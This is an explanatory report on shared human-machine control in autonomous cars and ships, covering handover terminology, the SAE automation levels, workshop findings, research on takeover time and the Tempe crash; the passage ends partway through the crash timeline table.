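# Shared human and machine control as a near-term safety risk in autonomous systems, and why it is hard to assess

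## What is shared control, and what does the human still do?

Shared control is any operation in which a human and a machine both have a part in control. Airline pilots share control with their autopilot, as does a driver with a car that keeps its own lane, or an operator who watches a ferry steer itself across a harbour and can step in. Most vehicles called "autonomous" also involve shared control, because somebody has to supervise them, take over from them or help them from a distance. The most modest form is already common on the road. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* (2026) cites Chinese ministry data showing 70.5 percent penetration in passenger vehicles for driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed but need constant supervision.

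### An ordinary handover

A handover is any transfer of control between human and machine, in either direction. *LEVELS OF AUTOMATION*, an explainer from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry association, gives a simple example. A car has a feature that drives by itself in slow, dense motorway traffic. When the traffic clears or the motorway is about to end, the feature alerts the driver in time to resume driving.

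The trip starts with the human driving. According to Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, a law firm's guide, the driver must check that the vehicle is ready and judge whether the moment is suitable before switching the feature on. Once it is on, the machine does all of the driving. It steers, accelerates and brakes, and it detects and responds to other vehicles and obstacles. The person behind the wheel must still be able to drive and stay receptive to an alert.

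"Receptive" is a technical term here, and being receptive requires less than being watchful. *J3016* (2021), the standard vocabulary for driving automation from the engineering standards body SAE International, defines the term and compares it to the way people can react to a fire alarm without having been monitoring it.

After some kilometres, the permitted stretch ends. The machine alerts the person and keeps driving for at least several seconds, according to SAE International. In that time the person has to notice the alert, look up, work out where the other cars are and what they are about to do, get hands and feet to the controls, and drive. This handover from machine to human is called a takeover. If the person does nothing for too long, some cars can bring themselves to a controlled stop in their path, which may be in a live lane.

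A takeover can also begin without any alert. If a front tyre bursts while the machine is driving, SAE International expects the person to feel the car pull to one side, take the wheel and drive to the hard shoulder. It does not expect the person to respond if the glass drops out of a side mirror, because the loss is not apparent and does not affect the machine's driving.

Four terms describe what happened on that motorway.

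The **operational design domain** is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as the kind of road, weather, speed and time of day. One of the standard's examples is a vehicle for use only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Many domains have less definite boundaries. For example, a motorway feature that needs clearly visible lane lines can carry on over a short stretch of worn paint by using a digital map or the car in front as a guide. If the lines stay obscured for longer, it has to alert the human to take over. The person in the seat may see worn paint in both cases but get an alert in only one.

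A **takeover request** is the machine's signal that the human must resume control. SAE International calls it a "request to intervene" and gives the example of a traffic-jam feature that reaches a crash scene it cannot get around, so the driver takes over and steers past. SAE uses the term only for systems that rely on the human to respond. A more capable car may also prompt the person in the driver's seat to drive, but it can handle the situation itself if nobody responds.

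The **minimal risk condition** is the stable state that a system should reach when it cannot continue. A driverless car in a city centre, for example, might switch on its hazard lights, pull over, park and summon help. The standard defines the condition as a stopped one, which works on roads but less well at sea, where a ship without propulsion drifts, and not at all for an aircraft in flight. For ships and aircraft, the term has to cover other stable states, such as holding position or flying a holding pattern.

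**Situation awareness** is the operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. For example, a driver who sees a parked car with its front wheels turned outwards understands that it may be about to pull out, and gets ready to brake. A person who looks up in response to a takeover request has to build this awareness from nothing, or almost nothing, while the car is moving.

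### Trading control and sharing it

On the motorway, control passed back and forth between the human and the machine. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank named this arrangement "trading control" in a 1978 study of how humans and computers control undersea vehicles remotely. The human and the computer trade control when they do the same task at different times, and share control when they do it at the same time.

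In some cars, the driver and the machine control the steering simultaneously. A motor applies a light torque to the steering wheel to nudge the car towards the middle of the lane. The driver feels the nudge and can go along with it or push against it, and the car follows the sum of the two efforts. Engineers call this haptic shared control. One car can combine simultaneous and traded control. If the same driver switches on adaptive cruise control, which holds a set distance to the car in front, driver and machine share the steering and take turns controlling the speed. The machine can also take control without the driver's consent, as when an emergency braking system takes over the brakes because a collision is close, then gives them back afterwards.

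Some human-factors researchers complain that their field uses "shared control" too loosely, for any arrangement in which the automation is imperfect and a person matters. They point out that most of these arrangements are traded control, in which the machine does the task and the human monitors it. Their stricter definition requires the human and the machine to act together on a task that either could do alone in the right conditions. A collision warning does not qualify, because the human still decides and acts alone. The computer that stabilises certain military aircraft does not qualify either, because no pilot could keep them in the air without it.

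The complaint is reasonable. Someone who never let go of the wheel has no handover to miss, so the two forms probably fail in different ways, and using one term for both can hide that. But people who study risk also need a term for the whole field, and many of them use "shared control". For instance, Correa-Jullian, Grimstad and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 4th International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, list among the open research tasks the risks of "transitions between different levels of autonomy and shared control with human operators". This report uses "shared control" in that broad sense, "traded control" when one party controls at a time, and "simultaneous control" when both act at once.

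### What is left for the human

Even the definition of autonomy includes a human operator. Correa-Jullian and colleagues define it as a system's own ability to sense, analyse, plan, decide and act to reach goals that its human operators have assigned through an interface designed for the purpose. Beyond assigning goals, the human can have one of four roles.

A *continuous supervisor* constantly watches the road and the machine, and corrects the machine when it makes a mistake. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language explainer on NewlyPossible.org, gives a test for this role: "if you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving".

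A *fallback on request*, like the person on the motorway, may attend to other things but must take over when alerted or when something has clearly gone wrong with the vehicle.

A *remote operator* drives from somewhere else, with live control of steering and brakes. SAE International counts someone standing beside a car as a remote driver if they hold down a button on the key fob while the car parks itself, ready to let go if a dog runs into the way. A remote driver may also sit in a distant office and bring home a delivery vehicle that has broken down and parked itself. Many people call remote driving "teleoperation", but FAME's *Remote driving* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded taxonomy, avoids the word because the literature does not define it consistently.

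A *remote adviser* guides a driverless car but never drives it. If the car stops in front of a large object in its lane, for example, the adviser might look through its cameras, see an empty bag and tell the car to proceed. In AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, a commentator named Koopman concludes that the vehicle keeps full responsibility for safe operation, and that frequent calls for help are more a matter of cost than of safety. He worries about a confused vehicle that drives on without calling for help. His conclusion about responsibility seems a little too neat, because an adviser who mistakes a concrete block for a bag has made an error that matters, whoever is formally responsible. The industry treats the job as skilled work. In August 2026 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, or AVSC (2026), published guidance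 on how to train, qualify and assess remote assistants.

European law similarly distinguishes advising from driving. DGITM (2024), the French government's transport directorate, cites a 2022 EU regulation on fully automated vehicles. Under this regulation, a "remote intervention operator" may do an on-board operator's tasks from outside the vehicle where that is safe, but may not drive it.

The best-known way to sort these roles is by level of autonomy, a grade based on which tasks the machine does and which stay with the human. Sheridan and Verplank's scale had ten levels, from full manual control to full autonomy. The usual scale for road vehicles, SAE's, has six.

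| SAE level | What the machine does | What the human does | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns or intervenes for a moment | Drives | Driver |
| 1 | Steering or speed | Does the rest of the driving and supervises | Continuous supervisor |
| 2 | Steering and speed | Watches the road and steps in when needed | Continuous supervisor |
| 3 | All the driving, in defined conditions | Takes over after an alert or an evident malfunction | Fallback on request, in the vehicle or remote |
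| 4 | All the driving, in defined conditions, and its own fallback | Nothing that safety depends on | Passenger; remote adviser |
| 5 | All the driving, wherever a human could drive | Nothing | Passenger; remote adviser |

Remote driving has no row of its own because the standard does not count it as automation when a human is driving from a distance. Emergency braking is missing from the upper rows because it acts only for a moment and does not change the driver's role.

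At Level 2, the person has to watch the road. At Level 3, they no longer have to, but they must take over when the car reaches its limits. At Level 4, the car handles those situations itself. Some Level 3 cars can pull over by themselves when there is a free hard shoulder beside them, but they are not Level 4 because they cannot do this in every case that calls for it. The person must therefore always be ready to take over.

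In September 2026, SAE International revised its standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*. The older names for the levels ("partial", "conditional", "high" automation) described the degree of automation. The new short descriptions mention the human at every level above 0. Level 3, for example, is automated driving "with human driving needed following an alert or evident vehicle malfunction". SAE warns that these descriptions are not the definitions.

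A level on the SAE scale describes the feature in use at a given moment, not the car, so a driver may pass through Levels 0, 2 and 3 on the way to work, with different duties at each. A role is what the design expects of a person, whatever that person is doing. A driver who ignores the road with cruise control on still has the role of driver, in the words of SAE International, "even while they are neglecting it". The scale therefore records how duties are divided. SAE states that the document is not a safety standard, and researchers also dispute how much any single grade can indicate about risk. The duties are still unsettled in places. After the United Nations adopted its first global regulations on automated driving systems, the international motoring federation (FIA) was still calling, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, for the roles of "driver" and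 "fallback user" to be transparent and the same across regulatory frameworks.

Ships have their own scales, but the four roles carry over fairly well. Operators often work in a shore control centre, a room on land from which they follow one or more vessels. They may supervise continuously, stand by for an alarm, steer the ship through a data link, or approve a change of route that the ship's system then carries out. *Evolving Perspective of Safety, Reliability, and Security of Autonomous Systems* (Morozov, Grimstad and colleagues, 2025) reports a shift towards such remote supervision at sea. It cites the Norwegian container ship *Yara Birkeland* and the Stockholm electric ferry *Estelle* as projects that show the need for carefully designed transitions of control. *Estelle* has an operator to assist it and is planned to become fully autonomous later. A ship responds slowly to its controls,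 so whoever takes over has to act well before the effect is due, whereas a driver may have to react at once to something nobody foresaw.

### Three questions about risk

In the motorway handover, the machine drove to the end of its domain and gave its alert as designed, but the operation could still have ended in a crash. Morozov and colleagues separate reliability from safety for this kind of reason. Reliability is a system's ability to do what its specification requires, and safety is the absence of unacceptable harm. Their examples are an industrial robot that works reliably beside people but has no safety sensors, and an autonomous car with a flat battery in a garage, which is safe but useless.

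Analysts commonly start describing the risk of an operation by asking what can go wrong, how likely it is to happen, and what the consequences are. Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick set out these three questions in 1981 and used them to define risk as a set of triplets, {⟨*s*, *p*, *x*⟩}, with one triplet for each scenario *s*, its likelihood *p* and its consequence *x*. For the motorway, one scenario is that the driver is asleep when the alert sounds. In another, the driver responds in time but steers into a car they had not seen, and in a third, the machine fails to detect that the permitted stretch has ended and gives no alert. Scenarios like these are easy to list, but their likelihoods depend on how often people doze, look away or misjudge a gap after a long spell without driving, which a specification of the machine does not include.

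Human reliability analysis is a family of methods for identifying the errors people can make in a task and estimating the probability of each. An analyst would divide the driver's part in the takeover into steps, such as noticing the alert, understanding the traffic and steering, and estimate the probability of error at each step. However, several experts at the workshop that Morozov and colleagues summarise argued that the existing models need adapting to autonomous operations.

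## Why is human-machine interaction ranked among the main near-term hazards?

Researchers who count human-machine interaction among the main near-term hazards usually argue that most systems will not become fully autonomous soon, so people will still help operate them. They also argue that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, which leaves people with the rare and difficult ones, and that the long quiet stretches between these tasks make people worse at them. The last two claims go back to "Ironies of Automation", a short 1983 paper by the cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about operators of industrial plants.

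Even automation that works well may not reduce failures if it makes the driver worse at handling the moments it leaves to them. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a driver meets 100 dangerous moments a year and mishandles one in 1,000, an average of 0.1 failures a year. A machine then takes over 95 of those moments and handles them without fault. The driver, now out of practice and looking elsewhere, mishandles one in 50 of the remaining five, which is still 0.1 failures a year. Few people doubt that good automation reduces the number of moments that need a person. The disagreement is about how much worse the person gets and whether designers can prevent it.

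### Why people stay in the operation

Forecasts of full autonomy have tended to be too early. Two universities, one in Los Angeles and one in Trondheim, began the International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety (IWASS) series in 2019 to compare safety problems across cars, ships, trains and aircraft. Ramos, Thieme and colleagues, in *Proceedings of the First International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, reported that the container ship *Yara Birkeland* was due to sail fully autonomously by 2020. In 2025, Morozov and colleagues were still discussing handovers of control on the ship. Meanwhile, robots had spread quickly through warehouses, where their tasks are clearly defined, but road and sea transport lagged behind, with some notable exceptions.

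At a 2021 workshop, a group discussing how to demonstrate safety was cautiously optimistic about the eventual wide use of vehicles at Level 4, and perhaps Level 5, but nobody in it thought this would be easy in the short term. Frizell et al. (2024), writing about highly autonomous warships, expect people to still perform some of the operational and decision-making functions in 20 years.

Technology is only part of the reason people remain involved in autonomous systems. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2021) point out in *Proceedings of the 2nd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* that regulators may demand a person on board, manufacturers may want one because of liability, and the public may feel safer if somebody is watching. Norwegian law required an autonomous bus planned for Stavanger to carry an employee with a brake button. At sea, keeping people involved also makes economic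 sense, because ships are worth so much that a control centre on land adds relatively little to the cost.

In 2026, people still have a part in most of the autonomous transport in regular service, though the part varies a great deal.

| System | Whom the operation relies on |
|---|---|
| Cars with driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot | A driver who supervises continuously |
| Airliners on autopilot | Pilots who supervise and take back control |
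| The *Estelle* ferry in Stockholm | An operator who assists the ship's system |
| Rio Tinto's autonomous trains in Western Australia | Remote supervisors |
| Waymo's driverless taxis in several American cities | Remote advisers, and staff who fetch a stuck car |

The claim that full autonomy is not coming soon still fits most of the systems in the table, but it no longer fits Waymo, whose passengers never have to drive.

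### What the machine leaves to the person

Bainbridge described designers who regard the operator as unreliable and try to remove them. The operator keeps whatever tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. In practice, those tasks are watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

Taking over an automated plant requires skills that fade without practice, so an expert operator may be closer to a beginner after a few years of watching the automation. It also requires knowing what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process before they touched anything, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time.

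Monitoring is hardly easier, since laboratory research had already found that people cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. The operator also has to judge a machine that was chosen because it does the job better than a person, often by weighing more factors, and faster, than a person can follow. Bainbridge concluded that employers must invest more in keeping operators in practice as automation improves, because the operators act less often.

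She argued from observation and psychology, and did not give failure rates for automated and manual plants. Even so, a group on society and individuals at the first IWASS meeting applied much the same reasoning to transport. Ramos and colleagues report the group's view that automation turns an active controller into a passive supervisor, who may not understand what the system is doing or know when to step in. People come to trust reliable automation and check it less often. They also remember their own actions better than those they watch a person or machine perform, so a supervisor remembers less about how the current situation came about.

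When a failure occurs, the supervisor must choose between making the situation safe, keeping the operation going and finding the fault, with no obvious order of priority. David Kaber, a human-factors researcher who spoke at the same meeting, described a related paradox in which operators who rely on simple automation for minor hazards may lose the manual skill they need for complex and severe ones.

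A fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 fits this account fairly closely. A self-driving test car detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before it hit her, but did not predict her path correctly or slow down. The safety driver was looking at a phone. The car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact, which was too late to help, since research cited by Thieme and colleagues found takeover times of 2 to 26 seconds. The driver was supposed to watch the road continuously, not wait for an alert. Bainbridge thought people could not keep up this kind of monitoring for long.

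### What the workshops concluded

In 2021, the IWASS group on human roles thought that engineers knew a good deal about the software and hardware of autonomous systems but much less about how people would fit in. Designers count on operators to step in promptly, but many systems do not give operators the means. A design that relies on a takeover has to allow time for every step, not only for noticing the alert. A separate group agreed that the current ways of checking human-machine interfaces were inadequate, though most of its members thought enough time and money would solve the problem.

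Workshop participants repeatedly discussed the handover of control between human and machine. In 2019, they called it critical to establish what information the operator needs at a handover, how the system should provide it and how long the handover may take. Participants who worked on testing listed verifying handovers among their main challenges. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, concluded from the 2022 meeting that risk analysts should examine a system's functions in each of its operating modes, including any shift in the level of autonomy and any control shared with the operator. A car that is safe under either machine or human control may still be unsafe during a ten-second handover, and an analyst can easily miss that risk.

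By 2024 the participants were also worried about automation's effects on operators over months and years. As automation takes over routine work, Morozov and colleagues write, operators may lose skill and become disengaged, which makes their interventions less safe. They ask designers to decide carefully who does which tasks and when, and to build in safeguards against complacency. They also want systems that can explain their decisions, particularly when a ship or car departs from standard procedure to avoid a hazard. The subject was on the agenda again at the sixth workshop in 2025, according to the B. John Garrick Institute for the Risk Sciences in Los Angeles, which helps run the series.

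### Why levels of autonomy can mislead

The workshops repeatedly criticised levels of autonomy. Most scales give the human less to do at each higher level, which can easily suggest that the human also matters less. Thieme and colleagues object that a lower task load does not mean an easier task. A person who must assess a complex system and a changing environment after hours of monitoring may have a harder job than one who was in control throughout, and the outcome may depend on that assessment.

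The 2021 proceedings include a five-level scale for aircraft. At the fourth level, the aircraft flies but may give back control, and the entry for the human pilot reads "Out-of-loop Asked by system". These entries are the scale's only description of the takeover, and they do not specify how much warning the pilot gets, what the pilot was doing before it, or whether the aircraft can cope if the pilot does not respond.

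The participants in 2022 added that levels of automation suggest a steady progression from manual to autonomous, which can make switching between human and machine control look simple and safe. A single level also describes some vehicles poorly. A ship's crew and automation handle stability, cargo and fire safety as well as navigation, and each of these may be automated to a different degree. The right degree may change several times on a 40-day voyage from China to Europe.

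Ørnulf Rødseth, a Norwegian ship researcher who took part in 2021, has proposed a scale based on how long the operator can be away. It defines four types of operation by how closely the operator monitors the machine and whether the machine can determine how long it can operate alone.

- In *operator exclusive* operation, the machine always needs help and the operator can never leave.
- In *operator assisted* operation, the machine can manage alone but cannot calculate for how long, so the operator has to judge how long an absence is safe.
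- In *autonomous control*, the machine can calculate how long it will manage, so the operator can leave the control station and expect an alert in time to retake control safely.
- In *full autonomy*, no operator attends at all.

This seems an improvement for anyone who studies handovers. It separates a machine that can predict its own limits from one that cannot, where the operator has to guess when it will reach them. As the 2021 group noted, it does not describe how the automation helps the operator. It would also still need a separate grade for each of the ship's processes.

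### An expert judgement, not a measurement

The workshops did not really rank the hazards. The white paper for the 2019 meeting listed five areas of challenge without ordering them by danger: the interaction of software, hardware and human operators; assessment methods; cyber security; law and regulation; and ethical and social questions. In 2021, participants who worked on risk models singled out software failure as the hardest thing to model, which does not show how many people it will hurt.

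The meetings were also small and by invitation only. The first had 47 participants, the second 49, and those of 2022 and 2024 had 30 each. Although the participants came from universities, industry and regulators in several countries, some took part more than once, so the conclusions from one year to the next are not fully independent. Five of the ten people in the 2019 group on society and individuals were also in the 2021 group on human roles, and the same four people edited the first three volumes. People who have spent their careers on human factors also tend to find that human factors matter. The workshops' conclusions may still be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four separate studies would be.

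Some support comes from outside the series. For a doctoral thesis on automated driving, Monkhouse (2022) ran a workshop in which practitioners also identified shared control as a problem for safety assurance. One finding was that engineers need to re-examine "controllability", the car industry's term for how well the people involved can avert harm when something fails. Engineers have traditionally been able to assume that the driver is already driving when the failure occurs.

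Ranking hazards from data would require accident counts for each type of cause and the hours or miles in which each could have occurred. The 2021 participants complained that regulators in different countries cooperate little on accident data, and that some crashes get wide attention while similar ones elsewhere get almost none. Individual accidents such as the one in Tempe show that human-machine interaction is a real hazard, but not that it is a larger one than, say, faulty perception, which was also present in Tempe.

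### Does automation remove more error than it adds?

Many developers would reject the argument's basic premise. They think people cause accidents, so a system that relies less on people will have fewer accidents. Ramos and colleagues name this hope as one of the motives for building autonomous systems. The best-known support for this view is a survey of American crashes from 2005 to 2007, in which investigators assigned the "critical reason" to the driver in about 94 percent of cases.

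That figure is weaker evidence than people often assume. The critical reason was the last failure in the chain of events before a crash, and the government agency that ran the survey warned readers not to treat it as the cause. A survey of crashes also leaves out the crashes that drivers prevented by noticing something odd, which a machine that replaces the driver has to prevent too.

The 2019 participants who worked on verification thought that software is more predictable than a person and that engineers can inspect it. With no human in the loop, engineers can also test a whole system in simulation faster than real time. But human operators adapt to situations nobody planned for, and the participants feared that an autonomous system would cope only with scenarios somebody had foreseen. Bainbridge had made the related point that designers' own errors can become a major source of trouble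 for the operator. On this view, automation moves some human error from drivers to designers, and one design mistake can affect every vehicle in a fleet.

### Skipping the handover

Another response is to accept that people make poor supervisors and stop asking them to supervise. One question collected at the 2021 workshop was whether humans are a good back-up for automation "at all".

Google decided early on that it could not rely on drivers to supervise a self-driving car. In 2012 it let employees use prototypes that drove themselves on motorways under the driver's supervision. The volunteers had promised to pay constant attention and knew that the cars were recording them, but one still turned round at 65 miles per hour to search the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone. Google gave up the idea of a supervised motorway feature and set out to build a car that would never need its passenger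 to drive, a project that became Waymo.

The crash record since then is the strongest evidence for this approach. In a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025), Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with benchmarks for human drivers in the same areas. They found about 85 percent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury and about 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The distance is too short to show much about deaths, since Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each person killed on the road. Waymo also chooses where its cars operate.

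Even if the result is accurate, it does not measure the danger of handovers, because it compares driverless cars with ordinary driving, which involves no handovers. To measure that danger, researchers would need crash rates for similar cars on similar roads, some with a supervising driver and some without. The comparison does support the more modest claim that a company can run cars without a driver to take over and still achieve a low rate of serious crashes, at least in the places it has chosen.

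Even driverless cars depend on people. In June 2022, more than half a dozen robotaxis stopped in a San Francisco street and blocked traffic for a couple of hours, until employees came and moved them by hand. That September, a robotaxi halted on tram tracks and held up 140 passengers for seven minutes before an employee arrived. Nobody was hurt, but Thieme and colleagues, who recount both incidents in the proceedings of the 2022 meeting, point out that the same behaviour could have worse consequences elsewhere and that stopping is not always the safest way to fail. Some of the human work has moved to people outside the car, and whether that solves the problem depends on how well they can do it.

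Not every operator can copy Waymo. A carmaker that sells to private owners cannot confine its customers to a few mapped cities, and a port or flag state may require a shipping company to keep people involved.

### Designing for the person

Many human-factors researchers hold a middle position. They accept Bainbridge's diagnosis but think it describes bad design, which better design can correct. To achieve this, the 2022 participants said, designers should start from what a person can perceive, work out and do in the time available, and should expect an operator who rarely acts to be less capable than one who acts every day. They should not start from what the technology can do and leave the rest to an operator, or add an operator merely because the law requires one.

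The operator might work to keep the system within the conditions it can handle, for instance by steering it away from approaching bad weather, rather than waiting to rescue it. That would give the operator something to do during quiet hours and should reduce the number of sudden takeovers. The 2021 group also suggested operating in places where a failure of the automation would do less harm.

When an autonomous system works reliably, the person supervising it can become less prepared to intervene. A small passenger ferry under development at the university in Trondheim in 2019 was meant to cross a canal about 100 metres wide in roughly a minute, while someone monitored it remotely. Its developers expected that person to be very watchful at first, to relax as the ferry proved reliable, and eventually to follow it on a tablet. Reducing supervision in this way is reasonable if the ferry proves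 reliable, but it also leaves the operator less practised and less alert if passengers have to be evacuated in the middle of the canal with no crew on board.

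## Why do people take over too late or badly?

To take over, an operator who has relaxed, like the person who might follow the Trondheim ferry on a tablet, has to notice the problem, look, understand it, decide what to do, act and steady the vehicle. Delays in the early steps make the takeover late. A fast takeover can also go badly if the person acts before understanding what is happening.

### From the alert to a steady car

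A driver who is reading a phone on the motorway when the machine reaches its limit can easily miss a warning light. If a sound gets their attention, they may read the message on the dashboard before they look at the road.

Drivers need more than a glance to understand the traffic around them. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?*, showed 34 people animated clips of traffic on a three-lane road, lasting 1 to 20 seconds. After each clip, they placed the other cars on a plan of the road and estimated their relative speeds. They placed the cars more accurately after longer clips, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, but their speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds. A driver who changes lanes five seconds after an alert may therefore know that a car is behind them in the next lane but not how fast it is approaching.

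The driver then has to decide whether to brake or steer. Braking hard is simpler, but it is dangerous with a lorry close behind. Acting also takes time, especially for someone holding a phone. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which drivers took longer to move their arms back to the controls than to perceive and process the alert.

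Drivers may still steer unsteadily after they resume control. In a driving-simulator study that Natasha Merat and colleagues published in 2014, drivers needed roughly 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

These steps overlap. A driver can put a hand on the wheel while still working out where the other cars are, so touching the controls is weak evidence that the driver is ready to use them.

### Four ways to become unready

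**Vigilance loss** is the fading of attention in someone who is trying to watch. Norman Mackworth demonstrated it in 1948 while studying why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. For two hours, participants watched a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps and pressed a key whenever it made a double step. They missed about 15 percent of the double steps in the first half-hour and over a quarter after that. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on monitoring is based on experiments like this one.

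**Complacency** is different, because the person's attention works well but is directed elsewhere. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), participants did two flying tasks by hand on a computer while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. They caught far fewer of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it kept changing. Other participants, who only had to watch the gauges, caught the missed faults easily. The participants with flying tasks could evidently monitor the gauges too, but had come to focus on the tasks that seemed to need their attention. Complacency is hard to train away because this is a fairly sensible choice when the machine is nearly always right.

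**Skill loss** affects even attentive operators. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator without some of the automation they normally relied on. The pilots still handled the aircraft fairly well, including those who rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step and recognising a failed instrument.

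**Loss of situation awareness** can affect a person who is alert and well practiced. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995), people made navigation decisions with an expert system that took over varying amounts of each decision. When the system failed, people who had left the decisions to it took longer to make the next one than people who had been deciding for themselves. They had perceived the relevant facts about as well, but understood less of what the facts meant.

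Shorter periods of monitoring should help people stay vigilant, and regular practice should help them keep their skills. But even a rested and practised driver who was reading a moment ago still has to work out what the traffic is doing.

### How long drivers take

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 experiments from 2000 to 2018, about five times as many as any earlier review. They defined takeover time as the time from the alert, or from the start of the hazard if there was no alert, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The experiments had 4,556 participants and yielded 520 average takeover times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

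Much of this range reflects how urgently the drivers had to act. Drivers took 0.87 seconds to brake for a prominent red stop sign in one experiment, and nearly 20 seconds in another that gave them a 60-second countdown. Across all the experiments, takeovers averaged 2.25 seconds in urgent situations, where a collision was usually at most 8 seconds away, and 3.95 seconds when there was no pressing danger. Drivers with time to spare tend to check the mirrors and adjust their seating position before they take over. Takeover time therefore depends on motivation as well as ability. This may be why Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect of age, even though some experiments compared people in their twenties with people around 70.

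To separate causes from coincidences, the researchers also compared conditions within the same experiment.

| Change in conditions | Average effect on mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget | 1.35 seconds slower |
| A handheld device in use | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with alert and unoccupied* | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Other traffic nearby* | 0.49 seconds slower |
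| An alert, compared with none | 0.58 seconds faster |
| A second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 second faster |
| An alert by sound or vibration, compared with a light only* | 1.41 seconds faster |

\* Five or fewer studies.

The effect of repetition suggests that many published averages are too optimistic. Most experiments tested the same people in several conditions, so after the first takeover they had some idea of what was coming. An owner whose car drives itself for months before it first needs help has had no such practice.

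Most of this research covers urgent takeovers, although an ordinary trip usually includes a planned handover at the motorway exit. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied unhurried handovers in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*. They asked 26 drivers in a simulator either to monitor the automation or to read a newspaper until the system prompted them to take over. According to the engineering magazine Eureka, the drivers were between 20 and 52 years old and travelled at 70 miles per hour. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. Those reading a newspaper were slower on average, and their times varied more.

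The range of 2 to 26 seconds that Thieme and colleagues cite appears to come from this experiment. It is a good guide to how early a car should announce a planned exit, but a poor guide to emergencies like the one in Tempe, because a driver who takes 25 seconds when nothing is urgent could probably respond faster in an emergency. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports the researchers' advice that designers consider the whole range of times and not just the average.

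### Why the slowest drivers matter most

The time budget is the time between when a takeover becomes necessary and when it is too late. Even when the average takeover time is well within the budget, many drivers can still take too long.

Here is an illustration with invented figures. Suppose takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, in which most drivers respond fairly quickly and a long tail of drivers respond slowly. Let the median be 3 seconds and the standard deviation of the logarithm 0.5. The share of drivers who miss a budget of *b* seconds is then

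P(*T* > *b*) = 1 − Φ( ln(*b*/3) / 0.5 ),

where *T* is the takeover time and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a budget of 5 seconds, ln(5/3) is 0.51, and dividing by 0.5 gives 1.02. About 15 percent of a normal distribution lies above that point, so about 15 percent of drivers are too late. For 7 seconds, the share is about 4.5 percent. The mean of this distribution is only 3.4 seconds.

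A second group of drivers has a lower median, 2.5 seconds, but a wider spread, with a standard deviation of the logarithm of 0.8. Their mean is also 3.4 seconds. At 110 kilometres per hour, a car covers about 31 metres each second.

| Time budget | Distance at 110 km/h | First group: too late | Second group: too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 153 m | 15% | 19% |
| 7 seconds | 214 m | 4.5% | 10% |
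| 10 seconds | 306 m | 0.8% | 4% |

The two groups have the same mean, and the typical driver in the second group is faster. But at 10 seconds the second group has about five times as many failures, all among its slowest drivers.

Experimenters often count the time budget up to the collision, so a driver can respond within it and still be too late to stop. A car at 110 kilometres per hour that brakes firmly, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 67 metres to stop. If a stationary obstacle is 5 seconds ahead, the driver has to start braking within 2.8 seconds. More than half of the first group would brake too late, though some could still steer round the obstacle or hit it more slowly.

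Real response times are skewed in the same direction as these invented ones. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, groups with slower averages also varied more (the correlation between mean and standard deviation was 0.82), so averages give some information about the tail. But the researchers warn that accidents may come from far more extreme cases, such as a driver who is asleep. The published averages also leave out participants who never responded before the simulated collision. For reasons like these, Zhang and colleagues decline to recommend a safe time budget from their data. Nearly all of the experiments also took place in simulators, where a slow response cannot injure anyone.

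### Too late: the crash in Tempe

The operator of Uber's test car in Tempe received no takeover request until the crash was almost certain. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board's final report, reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and cameras. The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour, and a woman was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk.

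| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian; the software classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other"; no predicted path crosses the car's | Looking down |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, at first a stationary one | Looking down |
| 1.5 | It detects an unknown object partly in the lane and plans to steer round it | Looking down |
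| 1.2 | It predicts a bicycle in the car's path and suppresses braking for one second, without an alert | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds and the software starts a plan to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
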